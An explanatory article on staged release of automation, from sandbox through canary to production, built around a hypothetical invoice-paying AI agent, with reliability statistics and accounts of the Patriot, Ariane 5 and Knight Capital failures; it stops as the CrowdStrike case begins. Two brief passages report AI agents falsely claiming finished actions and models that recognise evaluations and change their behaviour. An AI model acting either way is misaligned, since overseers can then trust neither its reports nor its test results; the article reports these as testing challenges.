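# Staged testing of automation from sandbox to beta to production, and why success at small scale does not guarantee safety in live use

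## What the stages are and what each one tests

Staged testing means releasing an automated system in steps, each with more real work and more real consequences than the one before. The system usually runs first in a sandbox, on made-up data, then for a few real users or on a small share of real traffic, and finally in production, the live system that everyone uses. Software companies have released programs this way for decades, and companies that deploy AI agents have adopted the same stages and most of the names. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes a majority of the company's incidents to new software versions and new configuration settings. Releasing in steps gives a team a chance to find the faults these changes cause while few people depend on the result.

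How much a test can show depends on how closely it resembles live use. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter on Google's testing practice, Graves calls this resemblance fidelity. Production has the highest fidelity, but it is also where a test can hurt someone. Every earlier stage gives up some fidelity for safety or lower cost.

A hypothetical company receives 100,000 supplier invoices a month, which clerks now pay. It wants an AI agent to read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, check the supplier's bank details and send the money. The company tries the agent on 300 test invoices, then gives it 1 percent of the live invoices (1,000 a month), then all of them.

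### From sandbox to production

A **sandbox** is an isolated environment with test data, where the automation's actions should have no effect on anything real. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it in security terms as a controlled environment that keeps a program away from every resource it isn't authorized to use. Testers also need realistic data. The eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox*, a US government definition for health software, requires enough of it to mimic the clinical system. Real data is the most realistic, but using it carries its own risks. The IRS, the US tax agency, tells other agencies to test with dummy data instead of live tax records wherever they can.

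So the company's team probably writes the 300 invoices itself. Graves warns that handmade data covers a narrow range of cases and tends to reflect its author's biases. An engineer who has never seen a credit note won't put one in the test set. The sandbox payment tool is a stand-in that returns "paid" without moving any money.

Nobody can come to harm in a sandbox as long as it stays isolated. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires that activity in the test environment not affect the live one, and that live information not enter the test environment by accident. The separation can be physical, with different machines, or logical, with permissions and settings that keep two systems on shared machines apart. If it is logical, the organization has to decide how strong the barrier needs to be. If someone leaves a working bank password in the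 company's sandbox, the sandbox is no longer isolated. Passing this stage is evidence that the agent can do the job with imitation tools on cases the team thought of.

A **staging environment** is a copy of the live system, usually smaller, that a team uses for final testing before release. The UK government's guidance, *Working in pre-production environments*, requires thorough testing in one before any software goes live and calls for a copy as close to the live system as the team can make it. Some parts must still differ from the live system. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) standard requires staging to include every integration with other systems but recommends using non-production versions of outside services. The Crown Commercial Service, the British government's purchasing agency, lets its pre-production system send email only to team members and addresses on a safe list.

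For the invoice agent, staging might use the real accounting software, a copy of last month's supplier list and the bank's test service. A pass is evidence that the settings, permissions and connections work together. This is useful because, according to Graves, configuration changes are the top cause of Google's major outages. The test could harm the suppliers whose details the team has copied, and anyone at the other end of a connection that turns out to be live. Google's engineers give a similar example, in which artificial traffic sent to a billing system could trigger requests to credit card companies, which would then charge real customers. The team can leave the dangerous step, in this case the payment, out of the test, but then that step remains untested.

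**Shadow mode** gets around the shortage of realistic inputs by running the new system on live ones. The team records its outputs but does not act on them. Google describes a version called traffic teeing, in which the old system answers users while the new one works on a copy of the same requests. Engineers can compare the two sets of answers before discarding the new system's. In the invoice case, the agent would propose a payment for each incoming invoice, the clerks would pay as usual, and someone would review the cases where the agent's proposal differed from the clerks' payment. Suppliers face little risk beyond the extra handling of their data. A pass is evidence that the agent's decisions on real inputs match those of the people it will replace.

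Shadow mode has limits for any system that keeps data from one request to the next. If the old and new versions share stored data, the copied requests can disturb the live system or distort the measurements. Agents are also harder to test this way because each step may depend on the result of the one before. If one step is a payment, which shadow mode does not actually send, the test software has to simulate the bank's reply, and the agent's later steps are then based partly on invented information.

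A **beta** is a release to a limited group of real users who know that the product is unfinished. The British guidance in *How the beta phase works* divides it into a private beta, for people the team invites, and a public beta, open to anyone who needs the service. Under this guidance, any older service keeps running until the new one goes fully live. *Why and how we're explaining 'beta' to users* (2014), a post for the public by government designers, describes the banner that warns visitors the service is unfinished, and adds that a beta service should still do everything it is designed to do. The data and the consequences are real, and the people affected have agreed to the consequences or at least had notice of them. A pass is evidence that the system works for that group, which may not resemble everybody else. For example, if the company asked suppliers to volunteer, those with tidy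 invoices would probably be the ones who came forward.

A **canary release** is a time-limited release to a small share of live traffic, which the team compares with the rest before expanding the release. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to detect gas. Google's engineers call the part of the service that gets the change the canary and the remainder the control. Users in a canary often don't know they are in one. The invented company chooses a canary over a beta for its 1 percent stage. A program picks 1 in every 100 invoices at random for the agent to pay, and clerks pay the other 99,000. A manager then compares wrong payments, late payments and complaints between the two groups. Because the money is real, mistakes can harm the company and any supplier in the sample.

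A pass means that the agent did no worse than the clerks on the measures the manager chose, for that share of the work and over that period. How large and how long a canary has to be depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the team is looking for. Teams often widen it in several steps. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the company's systems for switching on features gradually tend to pause at between 1 and 10 percent of users.

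**Production** is the live system, with real users, data and consequences. The Office of the Public Guardian, another British agency, defines its production environment similarly, and treats a separate pre-production stage as common but not necessary for its services. Few teams use every stage described here. As Graves points out, a fault that shows up in production is already affecting users. Good results in production are the best evidence available, but they cover only the conditions the system has met so far.

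When a release goes wrong, the usual remedy is a **rollback**, a return to the previous version. Google has tools that monitor each newly started server for a while and roll the change back automatically if the server crashes or misbehaves. A rollback restores the software but does not undo actions the software has already taken. This hardly matters for a faulty map page, because the next visitor sees the old, correct page. But if the invoice agent has sent 40 payments to the wrong account, a rollback only prevents further ones, and the company still has to ask its bank about the 40 already sent.

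### Scripts and agents

Engineers developed most of these stages for programs that follow fixed steps. A script for paying invoices might read the total from one field and the order number from another, look up the order, and pay if the order amount matches the total. Given the same invoice and records, it does the same thing every time, including any mistakes, so a correct result in testing is good evidence that it will handle the same case correctly later.

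An **agent** is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, files or a database. The model needs other software to do this. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can request a tool but cannot run one. The program that runs the model's tool calls and manages its input is the **harness**. Some papers call this program the scaffold. Hugging Face prefers to keep "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that usage has not settled.

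An agent processes a single invoice roughly as follows. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the text of the invoice. The model replies with a request to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model requests a payment, passes the case to a clerk or stops without resolving the case. The sequence isn't written in advance, so if the order number is missing, the agent might search by supplier name, email the supplier or pay anyway.

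It might also do one of these today and another tomorrow. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, calculates how this variation affects reliability. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). One correct run on each of the 300 test invoices is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a script.

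Anthropic's engineers caution that a test of an agent covers the model and the harness together, so a team that changes the harness before release is releasing something it hasn't tested. They also warn that an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so the company should check its records rather than rely on the agent's closing message.

An agent's behavior also depends on the text its model receives. Models process text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and the **context window** is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. The instructions, the invoice, the tool results and the record of earlier steps all have to fit in it. If one agent works through a long batch, how it handles the five-hundredth invoice can depend on the record of the first 499, or on a summary of that record, since many harnesses shorten the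 history when space runs low. Tests often remove this dependence on purpose. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment so that one trial can't influence the next. This makes the measurement fair, but it doesn't reproduce the conditions of a long day of live work.

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and adjust their behavior to match, and lists this among the new difficulties for safety testing. For example, an invoice from "Test Supplier 1" for exactly $1,000.00 would be a fairly strong sign of a test.

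### What changes between a small trial and live use

Four things change as the invoice agent moves from its trial to all of the company's work. The figures below assume about 20 working days a month.

| | Sandbox | 1 percent of live work | All live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 300 in total | 1,000 a month | 100,000 a month |
| Kind of cases | Invoices the team wrote | A random sample of what suppliers send | Everything suppliers send |
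| Length of run | One invoice, then a fresh start | About 50 invoices in a day | About 5,000 invoices in a day, divided among long-running agents |
| Real authority | None, since the payment tool is a stand-in | Real payments to the suppliers in the sample | Real payments to every supplier |

The company controls three of these directly. It can hold the agent at 1,000 invoices for another month, restart it after every invoice, or require a clerk's approval for each payment. The suppliers determine the kind of invoice, and every increase in the number of invoices brings kinds the agent has not processed before.

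## What the 1990s established about passed tests

Safety-critical software can kill people or destroy equipment the first time it fails in live use, so its engineers had to work out early what a clean test record proves. Much of what they learned dates from the 1990s. Two accidents in that decade involved software that had been in service for years, and official investigations traced each accident to a calculation in that software.

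### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

Once the radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and ignored everything outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer calculated by multiplying the system clock's count of tenths of a second by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it used a value that was slightly too small. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University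 of Toronto page, gives the error as about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second.

After one hour, or 36,000 tenths of a second, the error is about 0.0034 seconds. After a hundred hours, or 3.6 million tenths, it is about a third of a second. GAO calculated how far this error moved the range gate for a Scud.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
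|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours, the radar looked in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explained how an incomplete software change made a nearly harmless clock error dangerous. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so a slow clock doesn't matter much when both readings contain the same error, because it cancels out. When programmers adapted the old software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time but missed some of the places that needed it. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

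The Patriot's designers had expected crews to run it for a few hours at one site and then move, but in the Gulf, crews mostly kept it in fixed positions. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed the gate shifting by 20 percent after 8 hours. Army officials assumed that other users didn't run the system for that long. They corrected the software anyway, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours. The correction reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

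On GAO's figures, a thousand trials of 8 hours each could have ended with the target still in the gate, and a tester who recorded only whether the system tracked its target would have marked every trial as a pass. The Israelis caught the problem because they recorded how the system was performing. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

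### Reused software on Ariane 5

On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never happened.

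Part of that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed this was because nobody wanted to change code that worked well on Ariane 4.

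During the flight, the alignment code kept calculating a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converting it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's path the number stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large. The unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same software on the same inputs. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

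The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to stay within a limit they had set on the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

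The tests also omitted the new rocket's flight path, although engineers tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. The full flight simulations used a software model instead of the unit. The project had planned to include the real unit but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered the unit already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw a definite risk in relying on separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The European Space Agency's response, described in *Ariane 501* (1996), included simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

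Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed this fault, because none of them would have produced a large enough number. The board also criticized the program's habit of treating software as correct until it proved faulty, and recommended the opposite.

### The rule of three

At Dhahran and on Ariane 5, the earlier record didn't include the conditions that caused the failure. A test can also closely resemble live use but be too small to reveal a rare fault. The size of this second problem can be calculated.

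Suppose a system fails on any given case with probability p, and that one case has no influence on another. The chance of a single success is 1 − p, so the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, how large could p still be? The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is the value for which

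(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

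For the invoice agent, 300 test payments without an error give an upper bound of 3/300, or 1 percent, on the error rate. At 100,000 invoices a month, a 1 percent error rate means 1,000 wrong payments. The agent's true error rate may be lower, but the test can't rule out 1 percent. An agent with a 1 percent error rate would process 300 invoices without an error about 5 percent of the time, and an agent with a 0.1 percent error rate would do so about 74 percent of the time.

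The live trial lowers the bound slowly. A month of 1,000 invoices without a wrong payment brings it down to 0.3 percent, or 300 wrong payments a month at full volume. To be this confident that the agent will average no more than 10 wrong payments a month, the company needs 30,000 invoices without an error, which would take two and a half years at the trial's pace.

The same formula gives the risk in live use. All N runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this to three stages of the invoice agent's release.

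| True error rate | 300 test invoices | 1,000 live invoices | 100,000 live invoices | Average errors in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 63% | 1 |

An agent that makes one wrong payment in 10,000 will probably pass the sandbox test and the first month of the trial. In its first month at full volume, it will almost certainly make a wrong payment, even if nothing about the agent has changed.

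### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical systems have much stricter targets. Civil aviation, for example, required certain equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the software would have to run to check such a claim.

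A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission would run, on average, for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than 10 copies. A proper test would take even longer, because a single failure is very weak evidence of the failure rate.

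Butler and Finelli then examined two proposed shortcuts. One was to plot how the failure rate falls as testers fix bugs, then extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Extending this trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

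The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This avoids the weakness of Ariane 5's identical backup if the versions fail independently. If each of three independent versions fails once in a million runs, two or more should fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. This dependence is very hard to detect when the versions are reliable. In Butler and Finelli's example, 100 years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, even though joint failures were hundreds of times more frequent than the designers believed.

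They acknowledged an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and calculated how well a clean record predicts future reliability. Suppose an assessor starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another, then watches a system run for time T without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has about an even chance of getting through the next year, and a 90 percent chance of getting through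 the next 40 days or so.

By the same reasoning, an agent that has paid 1,000 invoices correctly has about a 1 percent chance of paying the next 100,000 without a mistake. This figure depends on the assessor's starting assumptions. Statisticians have several ways to represent a lack of prior information, and another common one raises the chance of an equally long period without failure from 50 to about 71 percent. Both results are far below the confidence that aviation required.

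Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, after computers had become much faster. They noted that engineers could now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but that this shifted the main doubt to whether the test software worked and could detect wrong answers. They considered their basic conclusion still valid. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim is credible. How much a team can show depends on the system and on the evidence the team can practically collect. Checking that the invoice agent meets a target of one error in 10,000 would be slow but feasible.

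### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas hold only if the runs are independent and the live cases are of the same kind as the tested ones.

Tests are often not independent. Suppose the company's 300 test invoices come from 10 suppliers, and the agent handles each supplier's layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The team then has only 10 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 26 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* analyzes how an assessor should allow for such dependence. In one of its examples, consecutive failures require more failure-free testing afterward than the same number of scattered failures.

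A hundred one-hour runs don't replace one 100-hour run, because the chance of failure can depend on how long a system has been running. The formulas use a single value of p, but at Dhahran the chance of losing a target depended on how long the battery had been on. Butler and Finelli point out that when the failure rate changes over time, testers have to measure it at every point of the mission, which takes even more testing.

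Similar inputs are required because p describes a program together with a particular mix of inputs. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the beginning. According to Butler and Finelli, failures look random because inputs arrive unpredictably and some of them trigger a fault. The chance of the fatal conversion error was essentially zero on Ariane 4's flight path and essentially one on Ariane 5's, with practically the same code.

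Tests passed under old conditions can still provide some evidence of safety under new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes (2026)* estimates how much they provide for self-driving vehicles. In its worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. The calculation requires fair confidence that the new setting is no harder than the old one. Ariane 5's engineers could have made this assumption and been wrong.

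### Adding what is known before testing

The rule of three uses only the test results, but a team usually knows more. It may have reviewed the design, proved parts of the code correct or operated a similar system for years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when no failure has occurred, and that an analyst who leaves it out to be cautious can make worse decisions.

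Self-driving cars show why engineers want to use prior knowledge as well as test results. According to Strigini (2021), researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, a fatality rate of about one death per 100 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 in 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Strigini concluded that assessors have to combine road tests with what they already know, and that even this may not be enough.

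Prior knowledge may be wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system's chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but allows a 10 percent chance that the analysis is mistaken and the real figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is mistaken.

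Testing can reduce this doubt. Suppose the company holds the same beliefs about its invoice agent, and the agent then pays 300 test invoices correctly. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong would probably have made a mistake in 300 payments, so the chance that the company has such an agent drops from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. The expected number of wrong payments at full volume falls from about 100 a month to about 5.

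This is far below the 1,000 that the rule of three allows, but the 1,000 is an upper bound, while the 5 is an average over what the company believes. The average also depends on the guess that a bad agent would fail once in 100 payments. A cautious assessor would keep the 10 percent doubt but assume the least favorable error rate for a bad agent. After 300 clean runs, that rate is about one in 300, which is low enough for a bad agent to pass the test fairly often but high enough to be costly. The expected number of failures then rises to about 13 a month.

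In this cautious approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can support and then assumes the worst case consistent with them. But in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records that count a system's failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The invoice company would have the same problem if its log didn't separate payments to the wrong account from valid invoices that the agent refused to pay.

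Calculation cannot correct for prior evidence that everyone wrongly trusts. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems that passed thorough safety assessments and still failed badly. Ariane 5 is a similar case, because its engineers had real evidence about the inertial reference system from years of use, but relied on that evidence in conditions it didn't cover.

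If neither testing nor prior knowledge is enough before release, a team can keep the release small and add to the evidence through live use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes this practice mathematically. Early operation is limited enough to keep the risk acceptable, and each safe period supports a larger one. The size of the next step depends on the prior evidence and on how much harm a failure would do. With no prior evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula allows only small steps. After 1,000 clean live invoices, the company could pay about 110 more with a 90 percent chance of making no mistake.

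## Gradual release to live traffic and the outages it missed, 2009 to 2025

Companies that run websites also began relying on starting small in live use, mostly because they wanted to release software far more often than a long test program allows. IMVU, an online chat service with 3D characters, was an early and controversial example. Its co-founder Eric Ries wrote in *Why Continuous Deployment?* (2009), a post on his blog Startup Lessons Learned, that the company had released new code fifty times a day on average.

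IMVU tested every change automatically before it went live. *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (DevelopSense, 2009) reported that the tests took nine minutes on 30 to 40 machines, and installing the new version took another six. The company ran about 15,000 test cases some 70 times a day. *Continuous deployment* (jmason.ie, 2009) noted that this amounts to about a million test runs a day, so even if each test gave a false alarm only once in a million runs, there would still be about one a day. In a talk on the website of Stanford's entrepreneurship program, STVP (2024), Ries said that most of the 20 minutes between finishing a change and releasing it went into checking that it wouldn't harm the business.

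Even a million test runs a day cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Google's engineers say that tests in general have this limit, and that test environments are never quite identical to production. A live web service holds years of users' data and depends on other services that change independently. A company could pay for a full copy of its machines, but the copy would have no real users. Google's engineers find artificial traffic good at running all parts of the code but poor at reproducing the states that a live system gets into. For the invoice agent, a test could run every line of the payment code without including a supplier who changed banks while an invoice was waiting.

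Some faults will therefore reach production, and a canary release limits how many people they affect. Instagram's engineers built a canary step into their release script, which counted a release as failed if more than 1 percent of machines couldn't install the new version. They approved each step by hand at first, but later let the script continue by itself.

### How a canary release works

The team first chooses the slice, which can be a share of users, requests or servers. Choosing by server is simple but crude. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, an account by engineers at the food-delivery company CloudKitchens, describes a service that normally ran on only two servers. Adding one server with the new version and one for comparison gave the new version a quarter of all traffic. The company later set the share in the software that distributes requests, so it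 no longer depended on the number of servers. At 1,000 orders a minute, even a canary that receives 5 percent of traffic can affect 150 customers if it runs for three minutes before a rollback.

Next, the team needs a control group. Servers already running the old version may look faster just because they have had time to store frequently used data in memory. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, recommends starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary and giving both groups the same amount and type of traffic. Comparing a service before and after a release is riskier. If the release happens on a Monday, the team may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

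The invoice company needs to take the same care. If a manager checks the agent's 1,000 payments line by line but hears about the clerks' mistakes only when suppliers complain, the agent will look worse than it is. A fairer control would be another 1,000 invoices, picked at random from the clerks' share and checked just as closely.

The team then picks the metrics. Google's engineers advise using no more than about a dozen, and choosing ones that reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. A rise in processor use may not affect anyone. In the first, smallest stage, the engineers look for the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leave subtler measures for larger stages.

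The measurements must be separate for each group. Suppose a new version fails on 20 percent of requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic. The overall error rate is then

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percent

Without a canary, the overall error rate would have been 20 percent instead of 1 percent, so users see far fewer errors with one. But someone watching only the overall rate may mistake the 1 percent for ordinary noise, because the fault is obvious only in the canary's own figures. A team can also be misled if it runs a canary for 30 minutes but judges it by errors per hour, since that figure includes errors from before the canary started.

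*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google uses to automate the comparison, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system needs at least five minutes of data, runs a set of statistical checks and returns "pass" or "fail". One failed check is normally enough to fail the release. The system tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either one is healthy, so it can miss a fault that both versions share.

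The system also learns what is normal for each service, which reduces false alarms. But if an engineer keeps retrying a release that fails for a good reason, the system eventually treats the bad behavior as normal and lets it through. People have also ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Davidovich and Chamley suggest checking the comparison before trusting it, by confirming that two identical versions pass and a deliberately broken version fails.

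Finally, the team widens the release or rolls it back. CloudKitchens rolls back soon after an important check fails but waits longer before widening, because it usually takes less evidence to show that a release has a serious fault than to show that it works properly.

Teams often use two related tools with a canary, feature flags and shadow mode. A **feature flag** is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. A team can install the code everywhere while it is off, then turn it on for 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. A flag could control which suppliers' invoices the invoice agent may pay. A team can run shadow mode before the canary starts.

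### The conflict between size, duration and speed

A canary can only reveal faults that occur while it is running. A canary of 1,000 invoices has about a 37 percent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 invoice in 1,000, and about a 90 percent chance of missing one that affects 1 in 10,000.

Seeing a mistake doesn't always show that the agent is worse than the clerks, because clerks make mistakes too. Suppose the clerks get 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and the agent gets 2. In a canary of 1,000 invoices, the agent has about a 41 percent chance of making one mistake or none, in which case it looks no worse than the clerks.

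A larger canary finds rare faults sooner but does more damage if the agent is badly broken. For the invoice company, the figures are:

| Share of invoices | Invoices a day | Working days for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Wrong payments on the first day if the agent fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 5% | 250 | 12 | 50 |
| 10% | 500 | 6 | 100 |
| 100% | 5,000 | Less than 1 | 1,000 |

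This is why teams widen a release in steps. One day at 1 percent is enough to expose an agent that fails a fifth of the time, and the longer, larger stages can then reveal rarer faults at less risk. But the team may want to release something else before the steps are finished. Google's engineers point out that a team that releases every day can't run each canary for a week unless several overlap, and they strongly advise against overlapping canaries because it's then hard to tell which change caused a problem. If the invoice company revises its agent's instructions every week, it will never complete a 60-day canary of any one version.

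Slow faults go undetected for the same reason. Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 measurements of each metric, which can take several hours. That is long for a web release but too short to have exposed the Patriot battery's clock error, which became serious only after most of a day. Google's engineers say a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. For an invoice, that unit arguably ends when the supplier confirms the payment or complains that it never arrived, perhaps a month later.

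Other faults, such as performance problems, typically appear only when a system is busy, so a canary run at a quiet hour can miss them. A canary that receives only a small share of traffic can miss them at any hour. Suppose a new version sends two queries to a shared database for each request, where the old version sent one. With 1 percent of the traffic on the new version, the database's work rises by 1 percent, which nobody would notice, but at full release it doubles.

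Even perfectly run canaries would have these limits. In the four outages below, though, the staged process didn't cover what failed, and a larger canary would have helped in only some of them.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. Its order router split customers' stock orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order in the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

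In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Beginning on July 27, Knight installed the code in stages, on a few servers each day, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

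The staging probably revealed little about the new function, because the exchange's program hadn't started and the function had no orders to handle. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg, and the reused flag switched it on. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, for 397 million shares.

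Knight had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 that morning, with the market due to open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't set these emails up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unexplained shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

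Staff then made things worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers that had been working correctly, so the flag on incoming orders activated Power Peg there too. They had assumed the previous version was safe because it had run without trouble, but it had never received orders with the reused flag. Ariane 5's engineers made a similar assumption about software from Ariane 4.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement also required it to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. It also criticized Knight for fixing earlier problems too narrowly. In October 2011,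 after a weekend disaster rehearsal, one of Knight's trading desks had kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight added checks for that particular mistake but didn't review its controls over wrong orders in general.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

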